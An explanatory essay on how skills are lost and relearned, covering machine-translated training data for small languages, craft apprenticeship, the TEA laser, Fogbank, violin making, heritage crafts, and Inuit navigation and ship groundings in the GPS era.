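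The structure of Greenlandic words adds to the difficulty. The language strings suffixes together where Danish uses separate words, so a single word can mean "it can be expected to have been eating jellyfish". A word may therefore be missing from a program's training data even though all of its parts are there. Engineers get around this by having software cut words into pieces before training, but the cuts often fall in the wrong places. When Ploeger and colleagues compared the pieces with a linguistic analysis of 499 words and phrases, none of their four methods reached 35 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. BLEU also penalizes such languages heavily, since one wrong suffix makes the whole long word count as wrong.

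Machine-written training text doesn't always do harm. Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model on English text that a program had translated into Chichewa, a language of Malawi. Adding this text raised the model's average score on Chichewa tests from 49.6 to 51.8. The translator was one of the better ones available for Chichewa, and the developers chose and cleaned the English originals, which nobody did for the Greenlandic pages. The tests also measured mostly knowledge, reasoning and reading, and a model can do well at these while writing Chichewa that sounds odd to a Malawian.

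For Inuktitut, the same researchers used a technique called back-translation. They trained a program to translate Inuktitut into English and used it to turn additional Inuktitut text into rough English. They then paired each rough English sentence with its Inuktitut original to train a translator in the opposite direction. This translator learns to cope with clumsy English, but it learns to write Inuktitut from sentences that people wrote. If machine-translated pages were passed off as Inuktitut, it would learn to write from their errors.

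Experiments in English show that such a loop can ruin a model under extreme conditions. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models stayed usable when each generation's output was added to the original human text instead of replacing it. Small Wikipedias fall somewhere between the two cases because they still contain human text, but very little of it.

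### What current models can and cannot do

Zamir and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, on translating English into Inuktitut. It scored 3.6 on BLEU, or 5.6 with five examples in the prompt. Microsoft's commercial translator scored 11.9 and the researchers' own system 16.3. Their system had the advantage of being tested on the same kinds of parliamentary debates, news articles and children's books it was trained on. On a measure that compares letters instead of words, it only narrowly beat the commercial translator, by 45.7 to 43.5, and GPT-5 scored 24.5. GPT-5 was much better at reading Inuktitut, scoring 12.0 on BLEU when translating into English, though scores in the two directions are hard to compare.

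OpenAI and its competitors have released stronger models since then, and these may well do better. The evidence on progress is mixed even for much larger languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports BLEU scores for translation out of English by GPT-4o, from 2024, and the newer GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored higher in Malay, at 50.8 against 47.6, but slightly lower in Swahili and Bengali. However, BLEU treats correct paraphrases as errors, so it can miss real improvement.

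Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, avoided that problem by having models translate English into another language and back, then having other models compare the two English texts. They tested more than 50 models on 30 languages and found that translation quality closely tracked the amount of text in each language on the web. The quality gap between languages with little text and those with more was shrinking with newer models. If the training-data loop were the strongest influence on translation, the gap should be growing. The loop could still be slowing progress in languages as small as Greenlandic and Inuktitut, neither of which was among the 30.

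Burkert and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise bad grammar. For each language, professional linguists wrote sentences for the models to judge as correct or incorrect. Each sentence's correctness depended on a feature English lacks, such as the Finnish rule that the vowels of a suffix must match those of the word. The best model scored 0.36, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Many models that translated competently scored close to 0, and they mostly erred by accepting incorrect sentences.

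The linguists had kept the sentences that leading models found hardest, so the result understates how well models catch ordinary mistakes. But the direction of the errors suggests that a model asked to pick out the faulty text in a small Wikipedia, or in a training collection, is likely to miss too much of it. The Open Knowledge Association has added a second language model to check its translators' drafts against the source article, which is easier because the model can compare the two texts. It still wants people to check the drafts as well.

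### Phrasebooks for learners

AI-written books for learners of Inuktitut, Cree and Manx have appeared on Amazon, according to MIT Technology Review. Richard Compton, a linguist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, reviewed one that was supposed to be an introductory Inuktitut phrasebook and called it "complete nonsense". The programs behind such books may have learned from the faulty Wikipedia pages, but GPT-5's scores suggest that a model could write a bad Inuktitut phrasebook without those pages.

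The cause makes no difference to the buyer. An apprentice who shows the book to a mentor will find out within minutes that it is wrong, but a learner working alone may go on memorising its phrases for months. Customer reviews offer little protection when most other buyers are beginners too.

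## Craft workshops and laboratories: skills that written instructions did not carry

For most of European history, a boy who wanted to become a baker or a clockmaker had to work for one. His parents placed him with a master, who trained, housed and fed him largely in exchange for his labour. Formal apprenticeship was generally closed to girls. In *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (2018), the economists de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr bring together what historians know about this arrangement and use it to build a theory of economic growth.

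Apprentices began by making deliveries, cleaning and guarding the shop. The master explained little and trusted them with costly materials and valued customers only much later. The historian Sven Steffens described apprentices in Belgium as "stealing with their eyes". They watched, copied and experimented, and for most of their waking hours the master or an older apprentice was close enough to see their mistakes.

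Apprenticeship was risky for both sides. No contract could specify how well a master should teach, and an apprentice could not judge his training until it was over. A master could take the parents' money and neglect the boy, or the boy could learn the trade and leave before working off what he owed. Many English masters therefore asked for payment in advance. In London, 74 percent of engravers' apprentices paid one, compared with 17 percent of blacksmiths' apprentices. In many towns, guilds (associations of the masters in a trade) could also punish people who broke their contracts. An English law of 1562 required seven years of service, but the authorities rarely enforced it and many apprentices left early. About a fifth of those who did not finish their term had moved to another master.

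### How techniques travelled

Without some way of enforcing contracts, fathers would mostly have taught their own sons. According to de la Croix and colleagues, this would slow growth because young people would see fewer ways of doing the work. In their model, an apprentice who learns from several masters adopts the best technique among them.

Suppose a master's technique is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100. Apprentices who learn from one master each will score 50 on average. If they learn from m unrelated masters and adopt the best technique, the average is 100 × m / (m + 1), which is 67 for two masters and 80 for four. But if the four masters are uncles who all trained under the same grandfather, they work in nearly the same way, and the apprentice gains almost nothing by learning from all four instead of one.

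The economists think this partly explains why Western Europe pulled ahead of China, India and the Middle East before the Industrial Revolution. In China, training mostly stayed within the extended family, whereas in seventeenth-century London relatives trained between 7 and 28 percent of apprentices. Many newly trained craftsmen in Europe, known as journeymen, also worked in other towns before they became masters, and took techniques with them. The metalworkers of Nuremberg and the glassmakers of Venice made apprentices swear not to practise elsewhere, without much success.

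Historians disagree about how much credit the guilds deserve. Sheilagh Ogilvie, their best-known critic, points out that after 1600 technology advanced fastest in the Netherlands and Britain, where guilds were relatively weak. Guilds also limited the number of apprentices to keep prices up. De la Croix and colleagues accept much of this. In their account, guilds were better than clans at spreading skill where the state was too weak to enforce contracts, but became a hindrance once courts could enforce them.

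The evidence for the larger claim about growth is indirect, since Europe and China differed in many other ways and nobody measured the skill of craftsmen in 1600. The claim that techniques moved mainly with people is easier to accept, because few improvements in European crafts before 1700 had much to do with written knowledge.

### Pattern books and printed manuals

Printers sold books about the crafts for much of this period. De la Croix and colleagues judge that print played a limited part in training craftsmen and mattered more for science, and some who wrote about the crafts thought the same. In 1677 Joseph Moxon, a London printer and instrument maker, began publishing a series of guides to smithing, joinery and other trades. He told readers that the craft of the hand "cannot be taught by Words" and comes only with practice. In the mid-eighteenth century Denis Diderot, who was gathering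 descriptions of the trades for the French *Encyclopédie*, complained that hardly a dozen craftsmen in a thousand could explain clearly what they did. He wrote that some operations were so subtle that a writer had to do them before describing them.

Pattern books, which contained designs to copy, had a clearer effect. Thomas Chippendale's *The Gentleman and Cabinet-Maker's Director* (1754) had about 160 engraved plates of furniture, and cabinet-makers as far away as Philadelphia worked from it. A fashion could now cross the Atlantic without a craftsman bringing it. But Chippendale assumed that anyone who built the furniture could already choose timber, cut a joint and carve a leg. An untrained buyer could use the book only to order a chair from somebody with those skills. Such books gave trained people more designs to work from and did not compete with the workshops that trained them.

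### Stone tools passed along a chain

Apprentices watched, received correction and heard explanations all at once, so we cannot tell from history how much each contributed. Thomas Morgan and colleagues separated them in an experiment published in 2015. They used the oldest known kind of stone toolmaking, in which the maker strikes a lump of flint with another stone to knock off sharp flakes. This is harder than it looks, because the blow has to land near the edge and at the right angle.

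The researchers arranged 184 adults in chains of five or ten. An experienced toolmaker showed the first person in a chain, who practised briefly and then served as the model for the second, and so on. Each chain used one of five ways of learning:

- Reverse engineering: the learner saw only finished flakes and had to work out how to make them.
- Imitation: the learner watched the previous person at work, but the two could not interact.
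- Basic teaching: the teacher could also slow down, or adjust the learner's grip.
- Gesture: the two could communicate with their hands.
- Speech: they could talk as well.

Overall, learners who watched somebody at work did no better than learners who had only the flakes to study. Those who were taught did better, and those whose teachers could speak did best. As the skill passed from one learner to the next, quality fell and the advantage of having a teacher shrank.

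Learners had only five minutes, and every teacher after the first was a beginner, so the speed of the decline is almost no guide to a workshop where a master taught for years. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* also reports only six to eight trials for each way of learning, and no significant advantage for speech with gesture over gesture alone. In a further experiment in that paper, learners whose teachers could speak but not gesture did worse than those whose teachers could only gesture. Of all the groups in the two experiments, the speech-only learners were closest to someone reading a manual without pictures.

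### Building a laser from published papers

Scientists write for readers with years of training, and they can be far more exact than Moxon was about joinery. Collins (1974), the sociologist whose three kinds of tacit knowledge appeared earlier, studied how such readers learn to build something new. *The TEA Set* follows physicists who were trying to build the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. The device was fairly small and cheap, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to.

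Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and many articles were available. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, and their staff had visited, telephoned, or worked there for a time. One visit was often not enough, and builders went home, failed, and came back. Two of the scientists also found that a go-between who knew the details but had never built the laser was no help.

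In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins later gave an example of what the readers were missing. The laser needs a large capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, connected to its top electrode. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to that electrode. Those working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to fire.

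Laser builders could also aim for more precision than they needed. The laboratory that supplied one design passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed the metal roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

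The scientists often chose not to share what they knew, which complicates the evidence. Their universities were competing, and some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing else. A member of the Canadian laboratory remarked that a published article proves you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Secrecy therefore caused some of the failures, but it cannot explain all of them, because the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand how they worked. One scientist had four theories of how the improved version worked that contradicted each other.

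The written instructions improved. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but one American group that used it first phoned the authors to check the measurements. Collins also thought that somebody might reinvent the laser without help, since a French and a British laboratory had been at most six months behind the Canadians with a similar design. By then, a few firms were selling TEA lasers to scientists who only wanted to use one.

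Other skills took far longer to spread. Russian physicists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal, but Western laboratories could not repeat the measurements until 1999, about twenty years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the West.

### Fogbank: nobody left to ask

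The laser builders could always telephone someone whose laser worked, but an American government agency once had to restart a difficult manufacturing process after almost everyone who knew it had gone.

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material that goes into some US nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989, and the government later dismantled most of the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, started a programme to refurbish one type and needed more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined what followed.

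The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Its managers knew this and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. They considered a material that was easier to make, but dropped it because they were confident they could make Fogbank again. The agency's review of an earlier refurbishment had listed "we did it before so we can do it again" among assumptions that are often wrong.

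The plan was to spend two years on test runs in a new plant, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the staff found that the final batches were faulty. An emergency effort did not fix the problem in time, and the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008 instead of September 2007. The additional cost was $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready while it waited. The $92 million figure that sometimes appears seems to include the substitute twice.

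Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the faulty batches in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The first makers had recorded similar failures. Investigators eventually found that the original process had left a small amount of an impurity in the material and that a later step depended on it. Nobody had documented, tested for or controlled the impurity. The new plant purified its ingredients more thoroughly, which made the product worse. The team then added the impurity deliberately and monitored the amount.

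Complete records would not have helped much here, because the people writing them did not know that the impurity mattered. Retired staff could not have explained it either. While the old plant was running, its workers reproduced the right conditions every time by doing what they had always done. An organisation can have this kind of knowledge without any member being aware of it, and can lose it very easily when the work stops.

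The agency objected to this kind of description. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied having lost the recipe but conceded that retirements had made the restart harder. The Center read the audit as evidence of terrible management rather than missing expertise. That reading has some support, since GAO found that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the programme's delay. Still, the agency needed two years of test runs only because it had to learn the process again.

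The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) had argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if no new generation learned to design nuclear weapons, developing them again would partly mean reinventing them. Fogbank did require some reinvention, even though the engineers had a great deal of money, the small pilot plant that had survived, and the knowledge that the material could be made. The agency says that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. Outsiders cannot check this, but the new makers do understand their process better than the old ones did. Los Alamos National Laboratory is still worried about losing knowledge, and devoted an issue of its magazine, *The knowledge issue* (2026), to passing it on to younger staff.

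### Did anyone lose the art of the violin?

In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi's example of a skill beyond the reach of science was the violin making of Antonio Stradivari, who worked in Cremona, Italy, until his death in 1737. Polanyi thought it pathetic that scientists with microscopes, chemistry and electronics kept failing to reproduce what a half-literate craftsman had routinely made. Fifty years later, *A Comparison of Wood Density between Classical Cremonese and Modern Violins* (Stoel and Borman, 2008) still reported a general consensus that no later maker had matched the sound of the best Cremonese instruments.

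In a study published in 2012, Claudia Fritz, a French acoustics researcher, and her colleagues asked 21 violinists to try six violins in a dimly lit hotel room while wearing modified welder's goggles. Three of the violins were new, two were by Stradivari, and one was by Guarneri del Gesù, another great Cremonese maker. The players liked a new violin best and a Stradivari least, and most could not tell whether their own favourite was old or new.

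A hotel room is a poor place to judge a concert instrument, so the team repeated the test in a rehearsal room and a concert hall. Ten well-known soloists played six old violins and six new ones, and six of the soloists chose a new violin as the one they would take on tour in place of their own. In a third study, published in 2017, listeners in halls in Paris and New York also preferred the new violins and thought their sound carried better.

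*Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* disputes this, pointing out that blind tests with recordings have favoured Stradivari. It objects that in live tests loudness differs between instruments, and listeners forget how one violin sounded by the time they hear the next. With a recording, they can switch back and forth. These objections are reasonable for the audiences but weaker for the soloists, who could pick up any of the twelve violins again whenever they liked and who generally want a loud instrument.

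The trials undermine the reason for believing in a lost art, which was that experts could hear the difference between a Stradivari and a new violin. Experts mostly could not do so when they could not see the instrument. The trials do not show that modern makers can do what Stradivari did, because a soloist may like a new violin for quite different reasons. Nor can anyone now hear how Stradivari's violins originally sounded, because later repairers gave nearly all of them longer necks and stronger internal supports.

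Violin making also never stopped. Makers in other towns and countries went on training apprentices. They had hundreds of old instruments to measure, repair and copy, and players who told them what was wrong with the new ones. A craft that keeps all of that is in a much better position to recover from a century or two of decline than one with only a book and no customers.

### Rebuilding the shrine at Ise

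Some communities deliberately keep skills passing from one generation to the next. At Ise, in central Japan, carpenters rebuild the main buildings of the country's most important Shinto shrine on a neighbouring plot every twenty years, and craftspeople remake more than a thousand of the treasures and garments that belong inside. The first rebuilding is traditionally dated to 690. The sixty-second was in 2013, and ceremonies for the next, due in 2033, began in 2025.

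Because the shrine is rebuilt every twenty years, a carpenter can help with one rebuilding as a young man, lead the work on the next, and advise on a third. The priests renew the shrine for religious reasons and might not call it a training scheme, but it works as one because it guarantees work to learn from. After the last order for Fogbank, its makers had no guarantee of further work.

Even so, the rebuilding lapsed for more than 120 years during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. When it resumed, everyone who had worked on the previous shrine was dead. The builders had documents, and they were carpenters in a country that had never stopped building in wood, so they could draw on related skills, much as the Wampanoag could draw on related languages that still had speakers. Some details probably changed, and no one who remembered the previous shrine was left to correct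 them.

### Crafts at risk in Britain

In Britain, the charity Heritage Crafts keeps a list of endangered crafts, which IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025) describes as ranking crafts by how likely they are to survive to the next generation. Heritage Crafts' *The Red List* counts a practice as a heritage craft only if it requires a high level of hand skill and has been practised for at least two successive generations.

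Heritage Crafts' *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions* (2025) reports that, for the latest edition, researchers assessed 285 crafts and classed 72 as critically endangered, 93 as endangered and 115 as viable. Two years earlier, 62 were critically endangered and 84 endangered, according to Morris's Guardian article *Wanted* (2025). No more crafts became extinct in the meantime.

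The first list, in 2017, had seventeen critically endangered crafts, according to EXARC, an international network for experimental archaeology. Most of the increase since then probably comes from assessing many more crafts. The two-year comparison is better, although some of the newly listed crafts may have been in trouble for decades before anyone assessed them.

Machines and cheap imports caused much of the decline, but the way makers work today adds to it. EXARC mentions crafts with hardly any commercial market, few places to train, or no mechanism for passing on the skill. Many of the remaining makers work alone. An eighteenth-century master received a payment from the apprentice's parents and then years of cheap labour. A basket maker who takes on a trainee today has to pay a wage and give up hours of paid work to teach. A maker with plenty of orders can therefore still end up without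 a successor.

Extinction on the Red List applies only to Britain, and it can be reversible. The first list classed sieve and riddle making as extinct, but a few people have since taken it up again. Julius, in *Heritage craft is under serious threat*, notes that nobody in Britain now makes hand-stitched cricket balls. Workers in India and Pakistan still stitch them by hand in large numbers, so someone from Britain could go there and ask to learn beside one of them.

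## Navigation after GPS: Inuit hunters, ships' officers and Pacific canoe crews

Most of the crafts on Britain's Red List declined over several generations, but satellite navigation took over within about a decade, while people who had learned to find their way without it were still travelling and could talk about the change. The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces. Its satellites broadcast precisely timed signals, and a receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four of them to calculate its position, now usually to within a few metres. The user doesn't need to know anything about the surroundings.

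### Finding the way around Igloolik

Igloolik is a mostly Inuit community on a low island in Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic. Its hunters travel far over land and sea ice. They have few hills to steer by, and the magnetic pole is close enough to make compasses unreliable. The anthropologist Claudio Aporta began visiting in 1998 and travelled with the hunters. His *Old Routes, New Trails* (2003) describes how they keep their bearings without maps or instruments.

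Inuit hunters describe directions by four named winds. Uangnaq blows from the west-north-west, Kanangnaq from the north-north-east, Nigiq from the east-south-east and Akinnaq from the south-south-west. Terms for the directions between them bring the total to 16 bearings. A wind can shift without a traveller noticing, so hunters also look at the snow. Uangnaq, the prevailing wind, shapes a type of drift called uqalurait, which always points west-north-west. A hunter heading due north therefore crosses these drifts at an angle of about 67 degrees, and can do so in poor visibility long after the wind has changed.

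On open water, experienced hunters use the sun's path, the tides, the flight of birds and the direction sea mammals swim. They also know the stars and how the sea ice moves and breaks.

Trails in the snow disappear every season, but hunters break them again along much the same courses because they remember each route as a series of named places and views of the horizon. Aporta (2005), in *From map to horizon; from trail to journey*, quotes the elder Mark Ijjangiaq on the way to Naujaat, a settlement to the south. Ijjangiaq had not travelled the route for many years, but he described it lake by lake, including one lake that travellers have to cross because boulders block both sides.

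Boys in Igloolik learned to navigate by travelling with older hunters, who would ask them during a tea break, or after a hunt, to point towards a place out of sight. Dog sleds were slow and quiet enough for people to talk on the way, but snowmobiles are too fast and loud. Around 1959, Inuit families in the region also began moving from camps into permanent settlements, and their children then spent much of the year in school. Hunters had therefore been losing chances to teach for decades before GPS receivers reached Igloolik.

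### GPS reaches the hunters

The first receivers arrived in the mid-1990s. By 1998 about forty hunters owned one, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them were using it or learning how. Some had got theirs free with an all-terrain vehicle. Owners had to understand geographic coordinates to use these early models, and some receivers were never used. Receivers later became cheaper and came with maps, and their accuracy improved greatly in May 2000, when the US government stopped adding deliberate errors to the public signal. Hunters still had to keep the batteries warm under their clothes, and in winter the screen froze within seconds.

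Aporta wrote his thesis chapter on GPS with his supervisor, Eric Higgs, and they published a later version as *Satellite Culture* (2005). They found that people who had grown up on the land hardly used GPS and that skilled hunters used it as a supplement. Younger hunters, who knew less of the older methods, relied on it most.

GPS helped hunters considerably, especially in fog, which they regard as the hardest condition. The respected elder Herve Paniaq said he used to stop and wait for it to lift. On summer walrus hunts, boats go far out of sight of land and must carry enough fuel to return but leave room for the meat. With GPS, crews went straight back to camp, saving several gallons they would otherwise have burned searching along the shore.

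Experienced hunters often combined GPS with traditional navigation. On a caribou hunt in a blizzard, the elder Lukie Airut led his party back as far as the right lake, then asked a younger companion, Iyerak, to find the cabin by GPS. On another trip, a hunter went looking for a sled he had abandoned two days earlier in one of the flattest parts of the region. He steered by the snowdrifts and the only visible hill and stopped where he thought the sled should be. Aporta's GPS receiver showed that it was 0.9 kilometres further north. Without the receiver, the hunter would have had to drive in widening circles until he found the sled.

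A GPS receiver shows the direction of a destination but not the ice in between. When George Qulaut was returning from a walrus hunt in fog, an elder studied pieces of floating ice and placed Igloolik where a relative's GPS did. The elder still insisted on following the coast because he expected ice on the straight course. Qulaut said that both the GPS and the elder "were correct all the time."

During a search for a missing traveller in a blizzard, the man with the GPS led the rescuers straight towards their target. Another elder, Alianakuluk, realised this course would take them into pressure ridges, where colliding ice has piled up, and possibly on to the edge of the solid ice. He went to the front, steered by the Uangnaq snowdrifts and led the party to the same place by a safer route.

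When Aporta met Igloolik's elders in March 2001, they all admired GPS but worried about the young. They said that receivers break, that skills would disappear, and that inexperienced hunters might follow a straight line on to thin ice. Someone who had learned only to follow the GPS arrow would have no reason to question the route. Some hunters could already recognise GPS users' snowmobile tracks by how straight they were.

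Aporta and Higgs explain the worry using the philosopher Albert Borgmann's idea of a "device", something that delivers a result and hides the work behind it. Central heating, for example, provides warmth without anyone chopping wood. They argue that a traveller with GPS can still pay attention to the land but no longer has to. O'Connor's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* quotes their judgment that the traveller's connection with the surroundings then becomes "shallow".

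*Current Anthropology* printed the article with comments from other scholars. According to *The Meaning of Life cannot be found by Global Positioning Systems*, a student's post on a McGill University course blog, the geographers Palmer and Rundstrom replied that researchers in geographic information science had been studying these questions for more than a decade. The student adds that GPS led to places on hikes that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and that it too takes a long time to master. The student blames dependence on GPS on the lack of programmes teaching Inuit methods, and complains that no hunter in the article speaks of losing an identity, although the thesis quotes Alianakuluk's regret that people "are abandoning their Inukness".

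The point about teaching is the strongest of these, and Aporta and Higgs partly agree with it. They argue that hunters use GPS to cope with problems that settled life had already created. People with jobs and school-age children have to hunt at weekends whatever the weather, and they know the land less well. Aporta and Higgs also think most hunters in Igloolik would reject the idea that a GPS user is simply less engaged with the land.

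In Nunavut, it is increasingly common for younger travellers stranded on the land to reach experienced hunters by radio but be unable to say where they are, because they don't know the place names or wind directions. GPS coordinates would help the rescuers if the receiver still works. But no one has compared young hunters with and without GPS on the same journey, or checked whether more of them get lost than their grandfathers did. The evidence that GPS prevented them from learning is therefore the judgment of people who know both ways of travelling. That judgment deserves respect, but we cannot use it to separate the effect of GPS from the effects of school, snowmobiles and television.

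Igloolik's research centre also taught Inuit methods in its GPS course, hoping that people who came to learn about the receivers would become interested in those methods too. Aporta saw signs that this happened, though nobody formally evaluated the course. He also helped to produce a CD-ROM for schools with recordings, maps and photographs of horizons. It was meant to get students to talk to elders and go out on the land, and its teachers' guide included exercises for both.

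### Do drivers lose their sense of direction?

Psychologists can test people in cities far more easily than on sea ice. The most widely cited study, *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), recruited people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week, and analysed 50 of them. Each participant estimated their lifetime hours of GPS use, then found objects in virtual mazes without GPS.

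In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, surrounded by mountains, trees and pyramids. Participants saw two neighbouring paths at a time and learned which one had an object at the end. Some remembered where the path lay in relation to the landmarks, which depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Others learned a response, such as "go left when I see the pyramids". The researchers then paired each path with its other neighbour. The objects stayed in place, but the left path of a pair became the right path of its new pair, so people who had learned a response tended to choose the wrong path.

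Drivers who had used GPS for more hours did slightly worse. The correlation between GPS hours and score on the first such trial was −0.22, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse relation. Squaring that figure shows that GPS use could account for about 5 percent of the differences in score. Drivers with more GPS hours also noticed fewer landmarks in a second maze and drew poorer maps of it.

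Three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second trial of the first maze. The correlation was −0.68, but with so few people the plausible range ran from −0.91 to −0.10. On the first trial, which had shown the link three years earlier, the correlation was close to zero. Across both mazes and both ways of measuring GPS use, 7 of the 22 comparisons over time were statistically significant. All seven pointed to harm, but the researchers had used a one-sided test, which could detect only harm.

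An alternative explanation is that people who get lost easily use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot checked this with a questionnaire on sense of direction. Heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction lower, and the researchers concluded that GPS had caused the decline. But the questionnaire predicted performance too poorly to rule out that heavy users were worse navigators to begin with. In the same study, people who rated themselves highly learned the first maze faster but made more mistakes on its second trial, and their ratings had no significant relation to any result in the second maze.

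Topete, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *How is GPS used?* that both explanations may be true, since nervous navigators may use GPS more and so practise less. Among the 61 people they tested on a virtual campus, those who felt more dependent on GPS learned its layout less well, with a correlation of −0.34. Performance had a weaker link with how often people followed turn-by-turn directions, and that link was not statistically significant. Their larger group of 249 used GPS most often for arrival times and traffic, which knowing the streets would not provide. They also used it less in places they knew.

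Other results are weaker still. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, tested 108 Chinese students and found no significant link between dependence on GPS and how fast or accurately they found a building after seeing it on a map. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, used phone logs to track how much 217 people in Canada and Australia used Google Maps over two weeks. Use was unrelated to sense of direction or to skill at mentally rotating shapes. Phone logs are a better record than people's memories of their lifetime GPS hours, but people who travelled further used the app more, so the logged minutes partly measured how much they moved around.

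Among older people, it seems plausible that a poor sense of direction leads to reliance on GPS, rather than the reverse. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, a 2025 study, reports that older drivers who used GPS for the whole journey to a new destination rated their sense of direction lower than those who used it only as a backup. Some of those who relied on it throughout may be driving to places they would otherwise avoid.

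The best overall estimate comes from *GPS use and navigation ability*, a 2024 review in which Miola, Muffato and colleagues combined 18 studies. GPS use had small negative correlations with knowledge of the surroundings (−0.18) and self-rated sense of direction (−0.25), and no significant correlation with success in finding the way. The reviewers rated 69 percent of the studies they examined as having a moderate or high risk of bias. They also noted that most wayfinding experiments let people keep the GPS during the test, so there is hardly any evidence on how well long-term users find their way without it.

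People who follow a GPS route probably learn less about that route. It is still unclear whether years of this weaken general navigational ability, and to find out convincingly, researchers would need to randomly assign drivers to go without GPS for a year or more. The Inuit case also involves a larger loss than any of these experiments could detect. A Montreal driver whose phone dies can read street signs or ask a passer-by, but someone on the ice whose GPS fails has no other guide if they never learned to read the snowdrifts and winds.

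### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

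The ship had left Bermuda around noon the previous day. About an hour later, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver gave a brief, faint alarm and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known one using only the ship's heading and speed. This method does not account for wind or current, which were pushing the ship westward. The receiver showed the change with the small letters "DR" on its display and kept sending positions to the autopilot, which was not programmed to recognise the change.

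The error grew by about half a mile an hour, too little to notice from one hour to the next. The officers on watch plotted the ship's position every hour, as they should have, but always took it from the GPS. The bridge also had a working receiver for Loran-C, a separate navigation system that used radio stations on land. Comparing the two positions once would have shown the error, but nobody did so until after the ship ran aground, about 34 hours after leaving port.

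Several safeguards failed because they depended on the same faulty information. The autopilot was supposed to sound an alarm if the GPS position drifted too far from its own dead reckoning, but the GPS was now using dead reckoning too, so the two positions agreed. The map on the radar display was also positioned by GPS. On the second evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar exactly where the map showed the one that marks the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, but glare on the water kept him from identifying it by eye. It was actually a buoy marking a wreck about 15 miles west-south-west of the entrance buoy, and the ship was off course by about the same distance in the same direction.

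There was other evidence, independent of GPS, that the ship was off course. After dark, lookouts reported lights that should not have been visible on the planned route, and fishermen tried to warn the cruise ship by radio. The second officer, who had taken over the watch, could not find the next buoy but told the captain he had seen it. The depth sounder could have warned the crew of shallow water, but they had left its alarm set to zero. Finally, a lookout saw white water ahead.

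These officers were qualified and could plot a Loran position in a few minutes, so lack of skill with the older methods does not explain the accident. They were not in the habit of comparing the Loran and GPS positions. GPS had worked reliably for about three years, and every uneventful voyage had made the comparison seem more like a waste of time. Experimenters have since found the same automation bias in doctors who read scans with the help of software.

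The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, listed "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge first among the causes. The others included the company's failure to train its officers properly in the automated system, the system's design, and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. This divides the blame fairly between the people and the equipment. A receiver that sounded a loud alarm until somebody acknowledged the failure would probably have prevented the accident, and so would a company rule to write down the Loran position beside the GPS position every hour. More navigation training alone would probably not have been enough.

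### The US Navy goes back to the sextant

Celestial navigation offers a check that no radio failure can affect. A navigator uses a sextant to measure how high a star stands above the horizon and notes the exact time. An almanac gives the point on Earth directly beneath that star at that moment, and the measured height gives the ship's distance from it:

distance in nautical miles = 60 × (90° − height of the star)

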